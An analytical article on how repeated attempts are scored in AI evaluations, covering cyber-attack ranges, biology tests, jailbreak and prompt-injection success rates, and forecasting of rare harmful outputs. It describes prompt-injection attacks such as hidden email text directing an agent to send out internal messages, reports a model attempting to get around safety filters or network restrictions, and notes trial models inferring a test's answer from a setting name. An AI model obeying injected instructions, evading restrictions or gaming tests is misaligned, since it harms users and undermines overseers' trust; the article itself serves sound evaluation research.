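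GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter tests, called Atomic Challenges, at least once. Its average success rate was 98% in attacks on simulated networks and 91% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 56% in evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools. The at-least-once score hides this weakness, so the average is more important for assessing an intruder who has to stay hidden.

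Astra scored lower than Sol on the first measure, solving only 20 of the 22 challenges. The two it never solved must both be in evasion, where it averaged 52%, because it succeeded in every attempt in the other two areas. Irregular also found that Sol was weak at operational security (avoiding being caught) and judged it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of attack from start to finish.

Irregular's newest test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular runs the model with several kinds of agent software and reports the success rate of the best one. This is another way of taking the best of several results, and it makes sense for estimating danger because an attacker can choose the software that works best.

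### AISI's results on The Last Ones

AISI publishes how many times in ten attempts a model completes The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. This count is more useful than a single score because readers can calculate whichever score they need from it. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded three times. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that a later version of the same model succeeded six times. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded seven times, and an early version of Claude Opus 5 succeeded eight times.

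| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Solved at least once | pass@3 | pass^3 | Eventual success if half of failures end the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.008 | 46% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.17 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.47 | 89% |

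The pass@3 and pass^3 columns use the unbiased formulas. The last column uses the detection formula, p / (p + (1 − p)d), with d = 0.5 and the share of successes taken as the true success rate p. With only ten attempts, all of these figures are rough estimates.

The "solved at least once" score is the same for all four models, while pass^3 rises more than fiftyfold. But few intruders need three successes in a row. The last column is closer to a real threat, and it nearly doubles. An attacker who risks discovery would gain much more from Opus 5 than from the first version of Mythos Preview, even though both can complete the attack.

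AISI's overall verdict hardly changed as the success rate rose. After Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI judged that it could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about Opus 5, which succeeded in eight of ten, and considered the two models similarly capable. These verdicts fairly describe the models' abilities but omit the difference in reliability.

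Published counts can also differ. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while OpenAI gives AISI's result as two of ten. With so few attempts, the one additional success raises the estimated pass@3 from 0.53 to 0.71.

AISI reports both the furthest step reached and the average number of steps completed on ranges that no model has finished, and these can rank models differently. Doing Life is a 23-step range similar to The Last Ones, with some basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. In results that Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 reached step 22 on its best attempt, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

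Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, but Opus 5 never did. If AISI had made only three attempts with Mythos Preview, there would have been about a 29% chance that all three failed, and AISI might have reported that no model could complete Cooling Tower.

For shorter hacking tasks, AISI usually reports average success rates over five attempts. It also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, but the best models have become too reliable for this. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. AISI would need longer tasks to find where these models' success rates start to fall. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and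 says the results therefore understate what the models can do.

### Zero Energy and the choice of which attempts to count

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its attempts at Zero Energy, one fewer attempt than GPT-6.2 Astra made. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Leaving that attempt out is reasonable when measuring what the model can do, but the Thinkingbox researchers count technical faults as failures. Under their rule, GPT-6 Astra would have 11 successes in 12 attempts. Its estimated pass^3 would fall from 1 to 0.75, while its pass@3 would still be 1.

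Reports of time and cost can also highlight the best attempt. Constantin states in the headline that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test in five hours. That was the quickest of the 12 attempts, and according to Thesis9 it took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. The median attempt took almost three times as long. Someone planning an attack would do better to budget for the median than for the quickest run.

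### A biology threshold based on compounding errors

One of OpenAI's biology tests came with an explicit argument about repeated steps. The model received five designed proteins and had to predict which would bind to a target. Only one did, but the model was not told this. OpenAI set 30% as the score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability, after consulting its own specialists and surveying 20 independent experts.

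OpenAI reasons that biological experiments are costly and that errors compound across steps, so a single step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project. It therefore expects a marked change in capability only when the success rate per step is fairly high.

The arithmetic supports this, but the result depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose a project has four steps that all have to work.

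| Success rate per try | One try at each step | Five tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 48% |

With five tries at each step, raising the success rate from 10% to 30% turns a project that would almost certainly fail into one with an even chance. But an actor with a 10% success rate could do equally well by making 17 tries at each step. A 30% threshold therefore makes sense only alongside an assumption about how many experiments the actor can run, and OpenAI does not state one. In the protein test, a better prediction reduces the number of experiments, but a laboratory that could test all five candidates would find the right one without a model's help.

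GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on this test and GPT-6 Astra scored zero. OpenAI retired the test in September after finding that some trial versions of the model had worked out from a setting's name, which included "single_true", that only one protein would bind.

The three biology tests that OpenAI introduced in the same card measure how closely a model's predictions match laboratory results. Pass@k requires each attempt to count as a success or a failure, so to use it, OpenAI would first have to decide how accurate a successful prediction must be.

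On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI compares the model with an expert score of 80%, which it calculates by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. These combined answers can be more accurate than a typical expert's, so a model that scores just under 80% may already be better than most of the individual experts.

### Do the danger levels include a number of attempts?

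OpenAI defines two levels of hacking capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Neither definition specifies a number of attempts, a success rate or a budget.

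Anthropic's definitions have the same gap. Its Frontier Compliance Framework has two risk tiers for hacking. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still depends on people for large operations. In Tier 2, it can conduct operations entirely on its own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

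Two testers applying the word "can" in such definitions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a Critical-level attack on each attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model can't do it, while a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

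OpenAI based its decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level on benchmark results and on long tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. The decision did not depend on a success rate. Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

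One success shows that an attack is possible, which justifies the word "can", but it doesn't show how many attempts the next target would take. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Attempts would also have been hard to count, because Astra could use up to 64 subagents in these tests, additional agents that work on parts of a problem in parallel. If several subagents pursue different ideas for the same attack, one official attempt contains several smaller ones. A threshold based only on the number of attempts would then be easy to meet or miss by changing the software around the model. A limit on total computing or cost would be harder to get around, because it would cover every subagent and every failed attempt.

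## How is safe behaviour scored when one failure can cause harm?

An attempt succeeds in a test of dangerous abilities when the model does something harmful, whereas it succeeds in a test of safe behaviour when the model avoids doing so, for example by refusing a harmful request. Pass@k and pass^k apply to both tests. The attacker's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is harmful, so it equals one minus the defender's pass^k, the chance that all k are safe.

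### The attacker's pass@k and the defender's pass^k

Suppose an attacker makes k attempts to get past a model's defences and needs only one to work. Either at least one attempt works or the defences hold every time, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

attacker's pass@k = 1 − defender's pass^k

The attacker's pass@k, also called the attack success rate within k attempts, equals 1 minus the defender's pass^k. This holds for averages over many scenarios and for the unbiased estimates. If c of n recorded attacks worked, the defences held n − c times, so the defender's estimated pass^k is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the attacker's estimated pass@k is 1 minus that.

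If a defence holds 99% of the time, the chance that it holds against all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one breach. The table shows the defender's pass^k for this defence and two stronger ones.

| Chance of stopping one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
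| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the failure rate to a tenth lets the defence withstand about ten times as many attempts with the same chance of a breach.

### OpenAI's worst-case defender success rate

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a version of pass^k for jailbreaks, which are requests designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. Over n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI calls the result the "worst-case defender success rate" and plots it against n.

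Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it. The test left out the safeguards that protect the public version, so it measures only one layer of defence. "Worst-case" here means the worst of the n attacks in the test, so a better attacker might still find one that works.

The grader also has to be right every time. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that this makes scores at high budgets more variable. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in a thousand as unsafe, a perfect model will score only about 90% at a budget of 100.

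OpenAI instead reports an average for another kind of attack, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction as though it came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an email containing hidden text, which tells the agent to send out internal messages.

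OpenAI tested its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker it developed. The share of queries in which the defence held rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches the first figure, and cautions that these percentages are not the chance of a breach in real use.

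The score improved by less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell about 18-fold. If every scenario were equally hard to defend, the chance of resisting all 100 attempts would rise from 2% to 81%. If the failures all came from a few scenarios, Sol's average chance of resisting all 100 could already have been as high as 96%. The per-query average helps estimate how many attacks will succeed in total, but it doesn't show how well a model would withstand someone who keeps trying.

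### Gray Swan's prompt-injection results

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to make leading models follow hidden instructions while coding, operating a computer or using other software tools. The attackers aim for serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models on attacks from these competitions and report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

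The two companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first and second quarters of 2026. Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter, covering 28 scenarios, and chose attacks that worked on many models.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, set of 1,810 attacks | Success within 15 attempts, set of 1,130 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 20.0% |
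| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not directly comparable. Sol is the only model in the table with a score on both sets, and its results suggest that OpenAI's set was harder. In addition, OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards.

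Attackers succeeded against Sol about three times as often as against Astra on one set of attacks, and about ten times as often as against Opus 5 on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 resists such attacks better than Astra, but the evidence is weak because the ratio between two models can change from one set of attacks to another. Testing Opus 5 and Astra on the same attacks, with the same safeguards, would show which resists them better.

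Even a 2.0% success rate gives an attacker a good chance of succeeding somewhere if any target will do. Because the rate is an average over 28 scenarios, it could mean a 2% chance of success within 15 attempts in each scenario, or a 56% chance in one and none in the rest. If results in different scenarios are independent, an attacker who made 15 attempts at every scenario would have a 43% chance of at least one success in the first case and a 56% chance in the second.

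As with ordinary tasks, putting the average success rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the wrong answer here, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol worked 3.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives 38% for 15 attempts, nearly twice the 20.0% that Anthropic reports.

The error can be even larger with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would give 99% for 100 attempts.

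### How often attacks work and how many scenarios they break

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, distinguishes the attack success rate from the break rate. The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that work, and the break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works.

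Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few attempts worked in any field, but Shade still broke most of the scenarios in hacking, influence operations, other harmful content and prompt injection, and fewer than half in biology and chemistry. Abdulhamid and colleagues explain that Shade explores many unpromising approaches by design. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the search was long.

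The break rate is especially important for Beam because Reflection has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where Reflection cannot limit the number of attempts or block a persistent attacker.

Anthropic reports the same two measures for prompt injection. The table shows results from 200 attempts per scenario with the models' extended reasoning on. In some tests, Anthropic added "probes", which check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

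| Model and type of task | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5, coding, with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Opus 5 had almost the same attack success rate in coding and computer use, but attackers succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. About 45 coding attacks succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. The roughly 15 successful computer-use attacks were all in the same scenario, so a developer might be able to remove the problem with one fix.

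The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes to Mythos 5, slightly fewer attempts worked, but attackers broke three more scenarios. Chance may explain the difference, since fewer than 40 of the 8,000 attempts worked in each test.

Adding layers of protection can help a lot. In browser tests that allowed ten attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 without extra safeguards. They succeeded in none when Anthropic combined probes with a second system that blocks dangerous actions. An attack then has to get past the probes, the model and the second system.

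### Why attacks differ from repeated attempts at a task

Attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. Ten attempts then give a 43% chance of a breach, compared with 10% if the chance had stayed at 1%.

Abdulhamid and colleagues found that a fixed attack succeeded against Beam 3.1% and 3.6% of the time in two prompt-injection tests. Adding a short written policy to the model's instructions reduced the rates to 0.3% and zero. They caution that the tests do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Shade, which does adapt, succeeded in most of its prompt-injection scenarios.

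The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of model. In an account of GPT-Red's development, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A developer relying on the human results would have thought the model safe in 87% of scenarios.

A model may also do well against an attacker because it trained against similar ones. OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach both to train and to test Astra, so the 99.79% result may not carry over to very different attacks. The jailbreak test is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, because the test's attackers were quite different from those in Astra's training.

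Once an attacker finds an attack that works, they can reuse it. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. Suppose attacks work 0.2% of the time on average, but the best one works half the time. If 1,000 agents each encounter a randomly chosen attack, about two will obey it, compared with about 500 if they all encounter the best one. The attacker's pass@k gives the chance of finding a working attack, but the harm afterwards depends on how often that attack works and how many agents it reaches.

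Attackers in tests also have advantages that real ones often lack. Anthropic lets its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target agent works, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, the detection formula gives the attacker only a 9% chance of succeeding. That chance would be higher if the attacker could open new accounts.

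A known attack may also stop working. OpenAI checks that new models resist jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which limits how long an attacker can reuse a jailbreak once the developer learns of it.

### Violations in ordinary use

Rare failures also add up when nobody is attacking the model, because it handles so many conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules. It took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 model replies.

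At that rate, Sol complies with the harassment policy in 99.9914% of turns. The expected number of violations in a million turns is 86. If turns are independent, the chance of none in 10,000 is

(1 − 0.000086)^10,000 = 0.42

or 42%. For 100,000 turns it is about 0.02%.

As with bulk fraud, the expected number of violations is more informative at this volume than the chance of having none. If a single violation could cause a disaster, the chance of having none would matter more, and even a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 would be far too high.

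Violations may also cluster, for example because one user keeps steering a conversation in the same direction. If they always came in groups of four within a conversation, the expected number per million turns would still be 86, but the chance of none in 10,000 turns, made up of whole conversations, would rise from 42% to about 81%.

The forecast is uncertain. When OpenAI used the same method to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual use, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which would put the harassment figure between 72 and 103 per million turns. Errors tended to be larger for rarer kinds of violation, and the automated labels may be less precise for them.

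A small change in a failure rate can have a large effect across many conversations. OpenAI forecast that violations of its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. That increase would mean about 200 more violations per million turns, though OpenAI judged the new rate low enough to meet its safety standard.

The same arithmetic applies when an agent oversteps its limits without being asked to. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, which could still mean up to 100 such outputs in a million. Anthropic found that the attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, and at least one failed because the restriction held.

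Developers must also decide whether to score each reply or the whole conversation. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of replies that follow its rules. For its tests of long conversations, Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A conversation with nine good replies and one harmful one would score 90% by OpenAI's method and 0% by Anthropic's.

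Scores for whole conversations can be much lower than scores for single replies. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm without the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app. It gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the longer conversations. Repetition alone probably does not explain the drop, because ten independent replies, each with a 99.3% chance of being harmless, would all be harmless 93% of the time. The longer test uses different scenarios and a stricter standard, and a simulated user can build on the model's earlier replies. With the app's instructions, the conversation score rose to 94%.

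## Can a few test runs predict thousands of attempts?

Most of the tests described so far give a model 3 to 20 attempts at each task. Someone misusing a model might make thousands, and a popular chatbot handles millions of requests. A small test can rule out some success rates, but a forecast for thousands of attempts also needs assumptions that the test can't check.

### What ten attempts can rule out

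Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. To find the highest plausible success rate, testers can look for the value of p at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.26, the 95% upper confidence limit. At that success rate, ten new attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Ten failures are therefore compatible with any pass@10 from 0% to 95%.

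The same reasoning applies to a perfect score on ten attempts. A model with a success rate of 74% would succeed ten times out of ten 5% of the time, so the true pass^10 could be as low as 5%. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy range are compatible with a success rate of 78%.

For larger tests, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows what the limit implies for an actor who makes 1,000 attempts.

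| Failures, with no successes | Highest compatible success rate | Highest compatible pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To show that an actor has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need to run about 60 times as many attempts as the actor would make and see every one fail. Few could run that many on a task that takes an agent hours.

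Published error margins can hide this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) gives zero when every attempt has the same result. A score of 0% from only three attempts would then have an error margin of zero and look certain.

### Why a benchmark's average is hard to extrapolate

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks provides more data for plotting average pass@k at small values of k and extending the curve, but the average behaves differently from the score on any single task.

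On one task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If ten attempts reduce it to a tenth, 20 reduce it to a hundredth. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues found that the average over many mathematics and coding problems improved much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by the same factor. (Strictly, the power law was in the negative logarithm of average pass@k, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

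Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold at once. The simplest case is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After k attempts, about 1/k of the benchmark remains unsolved, which is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. Most of these unsolved tasks have success rates below about 1/k.

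More generally, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). A smaller b means that more tasks have tiny success rates and that the average failure rate falls more slowly. The next table extends two of the invented models from earlier, both with a pass@1 of 50%, to 1,000 attempts. It also adds a third model with the same pass@1 but more tasks near p = 0.

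| Success rates | Failure rate after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 0.1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 (b = 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Concentrated near 0 and 1 (b = ½) | 17.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if success rates are distributed like this near zero. Their explanation accounts for an exception in earlier jailbreak data. Most of the tested models followed a power law over 159 harmful prompts, but attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, succeeded faster than any power law predicts. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down.

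A long-range forecast therefore depends on the hardest tasks, which are the ones a small test tells us least about. Two models with success rates of one in 1,000 and one in a million on a task will both almost certainly fail all ten attempts in a ten-run test. Over 10,000 attempts, the first is almost certain to succeed at least once, while the second has a 1% chance.

### How far can a forecast reach?

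Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task do not generally determine average pass@k for k above n, even with unlimited tasks.

A small version of their argument uses three attempts per task. In one benchmark, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, half the tasks have a success rate of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. On both, the model will on average solve a quarter of the tasks zero times, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. With only three attempts per task, we couldn't distinguish the two benchmarks however many tasks we added. After 100 attempts per task, however, about 1% of the tasks in the first would remain unsolved, and practically none in the second.

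Singh and Singh measured the size of this problem by calculating every value of pass@1,000 that would fit the results of 16 or 64 attempts per task. They used public data from Brown and colleagues, who recorded 10,000 attempts at each task. MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | pass@16 | pass@1,000 from the full data | Range that fits 16 attempts | Range that fits 64 attempts |
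|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 66.9% | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 15.8% | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

With 64 attempts the ranges become very narrow, but they assume that the tester has enough tasks to know exactly how common each number of successes is, and these benchmarks have only 127 to 140 tasks. Singh and Singh also give a cruder 95% interval that accounts for the limited number of tasks but uses only the share of tasks with no success. For CodeContests with 16 attempts per task, this interval typically runs from 10% to almost 100%.

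Even 10,000 attempts at a problem leave some doubt about a model's success rate. Llama 3 70B failed every attempt on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, and the table treats its success rate on them as zero. By the rule of three, the rate on any one of them could be as high as 0.03%, which would give the model a 26% chance of solving that problem in 1,000 attempts.

To get a single forecast instead of a range, researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution, from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task and calculates pass@k from the fitted curve. It also makes each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, because learning whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%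 hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues compared their method with two older ones on mathematics, coding and jailbreak data. Their method's predictions came closest to the results of 10,000 real attempts. The most common older method, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

The beta distribution can still give badly wrong forecasts. When Singh and Singh fitted it to 64 attempts per task, its forecasts of the failure rate after 1,000 attempts were 6% to 43% too high on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, the forecast was about 200 times too low. Llama 3 70B had a success rate above 20% on every GSM8K problem except one, where it was 0.13%, and the smooth fitted curve did not capture that one hard problem. Singh and Singh therefore recommend publishing the range that fits the data alongside any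 forecast that depends on an assumed curve.

### Forecasting rare harmful answers

A deployed model receives many different requests, and most of the danger may come from a few of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a much smaller test to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment will be.

The method starts with the probability that each test request produces a particular harmful answer. This is more informative than a single reply, because a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer will usually look safe when tried once. The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores. The score that one request in n exceeds tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of n, so the method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

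For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^(−6)) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

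Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. To avoid sampling millions of replies, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the tested model's token probabilities. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

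The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller test with complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether any request would produce harmful instructions more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases. This measure is closer to the real danger than the probability of one sentence. But none of these deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as its test, and the requests in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt or users whose requests change over time.

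Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much worse results on real conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace part of the error to chance, which on its own usually makes the forecast too high. But the forecast can be far too low when a deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a deployment of ten billion prompts will include about 100 of them. A test of a million prompts will probably include none, so a line fitted to its results would not account for them.

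Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its worst scores lie closer to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, retraining cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They have tested this only on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading systems.

Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples harmful answers from it, and corrects for how much more likely the alteration made each one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model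 to fail. Schwarzer and Niekum caution that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous.

Developers need such methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method of forecasting violations by simulating deployment becomes less informative as violations get rarer.

### More tasks or more attempts per task?

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between adding tasks and repeating existing ones. Milletarì and Kundu show how to calculate what each choice would achieve. They group results into three levels: attempts at a task, tasks in a business setting such as a bank, and the settings. At each level, they calculate an average and its standard error for pass@1, pass@k and pass^k.

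For pass@1 with M tasks and N attempts at each, the square of the standard error is

V/M + W/(M × N)

V is the variance of success rates between tasks, as before, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Running more attempts per task shrinks only the second term, while adding more tasks shrinks both.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A budget of 400 attempts then gives these results:

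| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Treating 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks as 400 separate pieces of evidence would therefore greatly overstate the precision. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3.

These figures apply when the tasks are a random sample of a wider set and the tester wants to estimate performance on that set. If only the benchmark's own tasks matter, the first term disappears, and the standard error is about 2 points however the tester divides the 400 attempts. A tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out one particular attack should use all 400 attempts on that attack.

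Milletarì and Kundu leave to future work how best to split a budget between tasks and attempts per task. By their formula, the best way to estimate pass@1 is to use as many tasks as possible, with one attempt at each. But one attempt per task isn't enough to calculate pass@k or pass^k for k above 1, so testers who want those scores need many tasks and many attempts at each.

Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate on Thinkingbox rose after training, but the error estimates show that any changes in its pass@5 and pass@20 could be due to chance. Training therefore seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

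*Don't Pass@k* uses a Bayesian approach that starts from an assumption about how likely each success rate is (the prior) and updates it with the results. The default prior makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Ten failures in ten attempts therefore give an estimate of 8.3% with a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, instead of zero with no error.

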